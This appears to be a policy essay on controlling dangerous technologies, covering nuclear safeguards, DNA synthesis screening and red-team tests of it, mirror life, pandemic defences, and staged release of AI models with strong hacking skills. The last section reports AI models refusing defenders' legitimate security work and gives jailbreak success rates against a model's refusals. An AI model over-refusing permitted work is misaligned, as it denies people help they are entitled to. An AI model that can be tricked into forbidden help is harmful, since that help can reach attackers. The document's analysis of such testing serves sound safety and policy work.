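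Zaidi and Dafoe include Stalin's early death and a successful American attack on the Soviet programme among the changes that might have produced a different result. Some people did call for an attack, including the military analyst George Eliot, who in 1949 wanted the United States to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Trying to impose an authority meant to prevent nuclear war could therefore have led the United States to start one.

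This is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and it involved two hostile powers, only one of which had the weapon. It is good evidence that rivals may refuse to create a powerful authority even when they understand the danger, but much weaker evidence about whether international ownership would work if they agreed to it. One part of the design, control of the uranium mines, would have failed anyway. According to Summerscales, prospectors had found so much uranium by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The chokepoint had moved to the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

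### The bargain that replaced ownership

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. The agency resembles the Authority proposed in 1946, but it inspects plants that others own.

The United States and the Soviet Union then worked out a treaty together, submitting identical drafts in August 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five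 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

This is roughly the arrangement of national programmes, pledges and inspectors that the consultants of 1946 had unanimously rejected. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, gives a reason it could work better than they expected. A small group of permitted holders has a motive to keep the group small, so its members help enforce the rules. Countries outside the group may feel threatened, but a powerful ally can promise to defend them. Japan and West Germany, for example, could have built bombs but relied on American protection instead.

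The offer of peaceful technology is more controversial. Trager cites critics who think it has led some states to develop weapons they otherwise would not have. India is the usual example. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test prompted the main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to start meeting in London to agree on what they would refuse to sell. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still has no power to compel anyone.

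### How inspectors account for material

The IAEA can't track every gram of nuclear material, so it has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to detect the loss. Its unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. The figure allows for material that would be lost in processing when making a bomb.

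| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines follow from how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. For spent fuel, the agency estimates one to three months, because the country must first separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. For plutonium that is already metal, it estimates only seven to ten days, so an inspector could meet the one-month goal and still be too late. The quantities may also be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the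 1990s that a skilled designer could make a bomb with far less.

Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a shop:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements are never exact, so the balance is seldom zero even when nothing is missing. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. If someone stole 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

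Checking the balance every month, with the same 1% error, would raise the chance of noticing an 8 kg theft within a month to about 33%. But it would also produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years, and each false alarm might mean accusing a government of building a bomb.

If inspectors relied on accounting alone, the pessimism of 1946 would be justified, at least for large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The agency makes up for the limits of accounting with cameras, tamper-proof seals and dust samples, which can reveal what a plant has been processing. Power reactors are much easier to check because inspectors can count the fuel rods. The agency has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, about as many as Barnard and colleagues expected a single diffusion plant to need. Its job is also easier because few countries have the plants that are hardest to inspect.

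Accounting for declared nuclear material doesn't reveal undeclared plants. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, parts of it at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places. About 140 countries have brought it into force. It is voluntary, and a government hiding a weapons programme has a reason to decline it.

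### How far the weapons have spread

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong.

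Between 1945 and 1964, five countries tested a nuclear bomb. Only five more have built one since. One of them, South Africa, made six in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Other countries stopped before building a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure, Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after their military governments fell, and Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003.

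It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. Countries that didn't want the bomb were the most likely to sign, so the low number of members that built one proves little. In South Korea and Taiwan, the threat of losing American protection probably mattered more than inspections. But inspections reassured countries that their neighbours weren't building bombs either, which removed one of the main reasons to start.

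The Khan network shows that determined buyers could get around the controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After helping to build Pakistan's programme, he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. Export officials in each country saw only some of the parts. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya.

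By then Khan had been trading for more than 15 years, but his customers were governments, because running thousands of centrifuges takes buildings, electricity and a trained staff. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design but was still years from having a weapon. The Nth Country Experiment, an American study of the 1960s, had suggested that knowledge was not the main barrier to building one.

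### Whether more nuclear states would be worse

In *More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might be less worrying than it seemed. He argued that the weapons make leaders cautious, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything a war could win. In his view, a country needs only a few bombs that would survive an attack to deter its enemies. He saw no reason to think that new nuclear states would be more reckless than the old ones, and he thought their weapons might prevent ordinary wars.

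Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that the organisations that run nuclear arsenals often fail to do what a rational leader would want. Officers may favour attacking a rival before the rival is ready. They may leave weapons exposed out of habit, or cover up accidents that everyone could learn from. Sagan had already documented close calls in the American arsenal, which had more money and civilian oversight than most new arsenals would have.

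Soon afterwards, in May 1998, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line of control near Kargil, in Kashmir, and more than a thousand people died in the fighting. Sagan thought this showed that nuclear weapons had not prevented a war and might have encouraged Pakistan to start one. Waltz pointed out that both governments kept the fighting limited.

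Nuclear deterrence saves lives overall only if it prevents enough wars to make up for the higher death toll of those that still happen. Suppose an ordinary war between two rivals kills 100,000 people and a nuclear one kills 10 million. If every war between them turned nuclear, deterrence would have to make war more than 100 times less likely to save lives. If one war in ten did, the average death toll would be about 1.1 million, so war would have to become about 11 times less likely. Nobody has enough data to tell whether deterrence is that strong.

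Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each new arsenal adds another chance of accident or theft. Waltz's argument is weakest on accidents and theft because it relies on leaders who can be deterred, and it would not apply if the weapons reached people like the leaders of Aum.

Both sides of the debate agree that one more nuclear state would not in itself end civilisation. The system has failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but governments have had time to adjust after each failure, which they might not have with a recipe for ruin.

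### Iran, and the end of New START

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

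Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for five months, though it aims to verify such material every month. The bombing had set back Iran's capabilities by badly damaging the enrichment plants, but it had also made the program harder to monitor, because inspectors were no longer sure where the most dangerous material was.

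The crisis also revived Baruch's argument about the veto. A 2015 agreement with Iran had lifted UN sanctions on the condition that they would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure avoided the veto but, much as Baruch's critics had said in 1946, it couldn't make a great power enforce a decision it opposed.

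Controls on the largest arsenals have weakened too. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Many countries without nuclear weapons see this as a breach of the promise to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty failed to agree on a final document at its review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and they had scheduled the next conference to open less than three months after New START ended.

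### Rivals that cooperated while they competed

The failure of 1946 left the arms race largely uncontrolled. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The first treaty to limit the superpowers' long-range missiles came only in 1972, and the number of warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s. Yet throughout the second half of that period, the two superpowers cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

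They did so even when relations were poor. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington about what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from Western governments, although it went on to build its bombs without a full test. Neither superpower had to trust the other with its own security to do this, whereas disarmament would have required that trust, because a side that disarmed honestly could have lost everything if the other cheated.

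So proliferation received much more control than competition did, but it still didn't require a supreme authority. Inspectors monitored a few scarce materials held by governments, exporters refused some sales, and powerful states used threats and promises to keep their allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. This contradicts the 1946 view that inspection could not work while the rivalry remained.

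A less flattering interpretation is that limiting the spread was part of the competition. The superpowers already had the bomb, and each had reason to keep it from the other's allies and from its own. Trager observes that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly limits everybody else. If so, rivals would probably cooperate to stop a technology from spreading once they have it themselves and don't want others to get it. They would have less reason to cooperate while each still hoped to get it first, or if the restrictions would slow them as much as everyone else.

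## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The rules on nuclear weapons mainly bind governments and depend on a few scarce materials. Biology has no equivalent of plutonium. Microbes reproduce, most laboratory equipment has ordinary uses, and scientists publish the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses so that others can study them. But to make a virus from a published sequence, somebody first has to turn it into physical DNA. Most laboratories that need long stretches of DNA buy them from specialist companies, which can refuse to sell.

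### Why suppliers form a chokepoint

A customer sends a DNA supplier a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of DNA, and the company makes a molecule with that sequence and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA for many purposes, including developing vaccines and cancer treatments. In 2002, scientists also used it to build an infectious virus for the first time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* gives the 2002 price as more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

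AI tools have made the supplier's role more important. They can help people design proteins or understand laboratory methods, but they produce only information. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a key choke point because it is where digital designs become physical.

Screening isn't a chokepoint in the strict sense, though, because some routes to a dangerous microbe avoid it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, includes a point from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters didn't need to order anything either, since he took his sample from the laboratory where he worked. Screening can therefore reduce the number of people able to attack, but some of the most capable would remain.

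### How suppliers check an order

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the usual procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match alone isn't enough reason to refuse an order. The supplier should refuse a suspicious order and, where appropriate, report it, but investigating the person behind it is the government's job.

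Suppliers developed much of this screening themselves. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a voluntary group whose members follow a common protocol. By one estimate, the members handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

Smaller companies may not be able to afford their own biosecurity experts. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers them a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which it developed with experts from four continents. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a system that uses cryptography to compare an order with a protected list. The foundation doesn't see the customer's order, which can reveal what a drug company is working on, and the supplier doesn't see the list, which could help an attacker.

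SecureDNA's system is a small working example of the kind of surveillance Nielsen hoped was possible, which detects catastrophic plans without reducing people's freedom. But its task is much easier than watching everybody, because it checks only one thing about a product that very few people buy.

### What the tests found

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped to found SecureDNA, tested DNA suppliers with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The person who placed the orders used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation. Thirty-six of the suppliers sent DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over.

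Members of the IGSC did no better than the rest. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that 12 of the 13 members in the test shipped fragments, which means that 24 of the 25 other suppliers did too. They add that the invented organisation had no laboratory. (Two of the four authors work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, so they have an interest in wider screening.)

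The IGSC called the test misleading, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The test doesn't show that 36 companies would help just anyone start a pandemic. Turning the fragments into a virus would take real skill, and Esvelt himself says that the 1918 virus may or may not be able to cause a pandemic today. The team placed its orders in October 2023, according to UNMC, a university medical centre in Nebraska. American rules on screening were still only advice then. But a legitimate customer for these fragments would normally have a laboratory, and hardly any supplier found out that this one didn't. Better software alone would not have prevented this failure to check customers.

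Microsoft scientists led a test of the screening software. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work the same way. In 2023 a small group that included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, redesigned the toxin ricin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the group not to distribute its paper.

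Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* two years later, in October 2025. Thousands of redesigned sequences had got through the screening tools, and the team had worked with the developers to update the tools before publishing. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. Secrecy worked here, but only because the tools could be repaired and the team had to keep quiet for just two years.

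The 3% is hard to interpret because nobody made the proteins, and many of the sequences that got through might not have worked. Ricin also doesn't spread from person to person, so a poisoner who obtained it could not devastate civilisation. But the fix only helps the software recognise altered versions of known proteins. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks new dangerous proteins will be much harder to recognise. Later tests reviewed by Zakaria and colleagues found that the updated tools still vary in how well they perform.

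### The law in late 2026

The United States issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010, and it was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House released a framework under which researchers who received federal money for life sciences would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

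The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, describes its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will set the standards and test suppliers, so exercises like Esvelt's should become routine. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

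The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that research without federal funding makes up about a quarter of the work on human pathogens in the United States. A later president could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress hasn't guaranteed.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Position in November 2026 |
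|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Researchers with federal life science funding, and their suppliers | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Suppliers generally, including those with private customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
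| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and users who choose to follow it | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

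Both parties in Congress and much of the industry support mandatory screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. A law would stop careless manufacturers from undercutting careful ones, and it would help AI companies by reducing the danger if their systems reveal too much dangerous information.

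### Why one supplier can undermine the rest

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster, so responsible suppliers may lose business. This is a small-scale version of the competition problem, but a national law can solve it within one country by putting the same burden on every supplier there.

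Internationally, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. The largest companies are among those that screen, so the share of DNA sold by screening suppliers must be far higher. But if a customer can find one supplier that doesn't screen orders, screening by all the others may make no difference.

Joshua Monrad and his colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio list their targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want buyers to have difficulty telling which suppliers would let an order through, and honest customers to get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

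Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. The supplier then has a 72% chance of stopping the order. An attacker who is merely refused can try another supplier, but if the supplier also tells the police, the attacker has a 72% chance of coming to their attention on the first attempt. So reporting matters about as much as detection. Even 72% is far below the 99.9% needed when there is one attempt a year, so screening has to work alongside other obstacles, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

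Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, cause a similar problem, because the manufacturer may never learn what the customer makes after the sale. The new American policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, much as some colour photocopiers block the copying of banknotes. Gronvall notes that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones or accept them as trade-ins, but doesn't require either.

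Near-universal coverage would require several things:

- laws in the main producing countries that cover every supplier, whoever its customers are
- a rule in the largest markets against buying from suppliers that don't screen, wherever they are
- screening built into every new machine at the factory
- shared standards and regular tests
- a way for suppliers in different countries to warn one another about refused customers.

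Screening orders for synthetic DNA does not require a world authority. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. They estimate that an American law could cover roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies that want those customers would have to follow it. A European law would increase that share. China has no national rules on screening, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and say that they screen.

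Market pressure has little effect on a supplier that sells only in countries without rules. It has even less effect on a government that wants a biological weapon, because a government can make its own DNA. Universal screening would therefore be a measure against individuals and small groups, the same threat Bostrom wanted the Panopticon to counter, but it would require monitoring a few hundred companies instead of eight billion people.

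### Mirror life, and agreeing not to build something

Screening is for capabilities that already exist. In the case of mirror life, biologists are trying to prevent one from ever existing.

Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, with "left-handed" building blocks in its proteins and "right-handed" ones in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, but 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 against making one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

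The scientists were worried because living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Much of the immune system might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it found enough nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody can test this fully without creating the danger. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Although some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, they asked funders not to support the work.

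Agreement over mirror bacteria was much easier than it had been over the atomic bomb. Few laboratories had the skills to build one, and no government had to give up a weapon or let its rival keep one. The scientists could also explain the danger in public, because the explanation would not help anyone build a mirror bacterium soon. Szilard's imaginary counterpart could not do that, because anyone who heard his secret could have used it.

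Scientists give up little for now by not making mirror cells. They didn't want to stop research on mirror molecules that can't reproduce, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The line between a molecule and a living cell gives people somewhere to start in separating useful technology from harmful technology, a distinction von Neumann thought nobody could make. Scientists still disagree about how close to a cell research should go.

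The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the work staying difficult. No inspectors enforce it, and a single laboratory could break it. That matters less while the work takes a large team and many years, because other scientists would probably notice and funders could refuse to pay. If better tools let a small group do the work cheaply, the world would need a stronger arrangement.

In July 2026 the US government applied a similar idea to work that laboratories can already do. It prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could have serious consequences for society by making a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the rule could apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list. The funding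 ban is harder to justify than abstaining from mirror life, because some of the experiments might help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks.

### What it would cost to slow science down

If we would lose little by giving up one branch of biology, would slowing science as a whole also be worthwhile? Clancy calculates the effects of stopping science for a year. The pause would delay what he calls the time of perils, when small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses, but it would also delay future gains in health and income.

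He introduces his model with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils begins. From then on, everyone faces an extra risk *d* of dying each year. Delaying the danger by one year spares the child that year's risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the delay saves an average of 2*d* lifetimes.

Against this, the grandchild loses the benefits of a year of science. Clancy estimates that one year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which adds about 0.125% to the value of a lifetime. World life expectancy was rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he attributes 56% of the rise to science, which adds another 0.261%. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if

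2*d* > 0.125% + 0.261%,

or if *d* is greater than about 0.2% a year. The full model adds population growth, delays between discovery and use, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being informative. Its break-even point is lower, at roughly 0.15%, or 0.12% in the version Clancy prefers.

Clancy estimated *d* from the forecasting tournament in which generalists and subject experts gave very different answers. The last two rows below show his simple model applied to a 73-year lifetime.

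| | Generalists' forecasts | Experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent number of deaths per year | 168,000 | 3.1 million |
| Extra risk of human extinction per year | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| Life saved by a one-year pause | about 1 day | about 20 days |
| Life or its equivalent lost through the pause | about 100 days | about 100 days |

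The experts' figures amount to another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 about every two and a half years. Even that doesn't justify a pause on this basis. The true risk would have to be three to five times as high as they estimate, depending on the model.

The risk of extinction can reverse the answer. The parent in the simple model cares about only two generations, but if everyone dies, all the later ones are lost too. With the experts' forecasts, slowing science is the better choice in one version of the full model if the future is worth more than 100 years of everyone's present welfare. Many people would value it far more highly. The generalists' extinction risk is about 140 times smaller, so on their forecasts the future would have to be worth at least 14,000 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the generalists. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, but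 nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so it is hard to say which group deserves more trust.

Screening is a much better bargain than a pause. Suppose it removes a share *k* of the danger and slows science by a share *s*. In the simple model, it is worth having if

2*kd* > *s* × 0.386%.

If screening halved the danger, it would be worthwhile on the experts' forecasts even if it slowed all of science by nearly 10%. On the generalists' forecasts, the limit would be about 0.5%. A check that delays a small proportion of DNA orders by a few days is unlikely to slow science by even 0.5%.

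It is optimistic to assume that screening would halve the danger, since it does nothing about state laboratories or stolen samples. Carelessly written rules could also slow research more than the screening itself does. Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, and because one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, universities may become overcautious. But unlike the case for a pause, the case for screening doesn't depend on the value of the distant future.

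### Detecting an outbreak and stopping its spread

Esvelt doesn't expect control of access to work for ever. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic on their own. He wanted to use the time before then to make pandemics much easier to stop.

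Screening belongs to the "delay" part of his plan. He also proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test bans, in which countries would agree not to run experiments that reveal whether a particular virus could cause a pandemic. He reasoned that thousands of people might be able to make a virus from a published sequence, but they wouldn't know which one to make unless somebody had identified it. He wanted laboratories to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents, so that the price of dangerous work would reflect its risk.

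Detection would rely on sequencing genetic material from sewage and travel hubs and looking for anything that is growing exponentially. Software that screens orders needs a rough description of dangerous sequences, but this method could find a completely new threat, because any sequence that keeps doubling is suspicious. It would be especially useful against a virus that spreads for months or years before people fall ill, as HIV did.

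People would soon notice a fast outbreak because it would fill hospitals, but they would have very little time to respond. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means five times as many cases. A vaccine that took 100 days to produce would arrive after 33 doublings, enough in principle for a single case to infect the whole world. If infections doubled every two months, they would only triple in the same 100 days. Vaccines can therefore do a lot against a slow pandemic that somebody has noticed, but protection against a fast one has to be in place before it starts.

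Esvelt proposed comfortable, reliable respirators for all essential workers, so that food, water, power, policing and medical care would continue while others stayed at home. He also proposed better ventilation and overhead lamps that kill microbes with far-ultraviolet light, which has a short wavelength and seems not to penetrate living skin or eyes. In 2022 British and American researchers reported that such lamps reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Conditions in schools and restaurants are less controlled than in a test chamber, and evidence on long-term safety is still limited.

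The amount of protection needed depends on how contagious the disease is. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others and protective measures block a share *b* of infections, the outbreak shrinks when *R*(1 − *b*) is below 1. So *b* has to be greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

| People each case would infect | Share of infections to block |
|---|---|
| 2 (roughly the 1918 influenza) | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
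| 15 (roughly measles) | 93% |

Two independent measures that each block 70% of infections would together block 91%, which is enough to contain all but the most contagious diseases. As more people become able to release a virus, police have to stop a larger share of attempts, but respirators and lamps would need to block the same share of infections. More releases would still mean more outbreaks to put out.

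This protection would also restrict people's freedom far less, since nobody would have to wear a camera. If a reusable respirator cost $50, a billion would cost $50 billion, less than a twentieth of the Panopticon's annual cost, though filters, training and lamps would add to the bill. The defences would help against natural pandemics too, which is one of Gronvall's reasons for wanting more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

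For diseases that spread through the air, detection and physical protection could eventually replace many controls on access. They can't yet, because most buildings have no germicidal lamps and few countries have enough good respirators. Even a complete system could fail if someone released several viruses at once, or if people stopped maintaining it after a few years without an outbreak. It would do very little for the first victims of an attack, since detection starts with people who are already infected. It also wouldn't protect crops or do much about diseases that insects carry. The best protection against a mirror bacterium is still not to build one, because one that lived in soil could keep infecting people even if they never infected each other.

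## AI models with dangerous cyber skills

A DNA supplier can withhold a physical product that a customer needs, but a trained AI model is a computer file. Training one that can break into well-protected networks takes a lot of money and skill, while copying it costs almost nothing. The developers of the first such models have therefore kept the files on their own machines, let customers use them over the internet, and reserved the most dangerous skills for people who defend computer systems. No law required this, and the company that started it expected rivals to catch up within about a year.

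### Who got access first

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

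Eleven outside organisations, all American, got access first. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic favoured defenders because whoever finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so the order in which people get the model matters. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.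 But it also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so the first 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those who needed access.

The company later found a way to reach more defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can instruct the model directly. From August, some business customers could have the successor model scan their own code and receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals whose credentials it had checked.

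OpenAI followed a similar course. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in a forthcoming model, Astra. Three days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model. AI systems had kept refusing to help many of them with legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

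OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. OpenAI uses "critical" to mean, roughly, that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get access to the full skills first, and other approved defenders would get it later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

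Everyone else would get a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for abuse. Still, a company with very many users can't rely on refusals alone.

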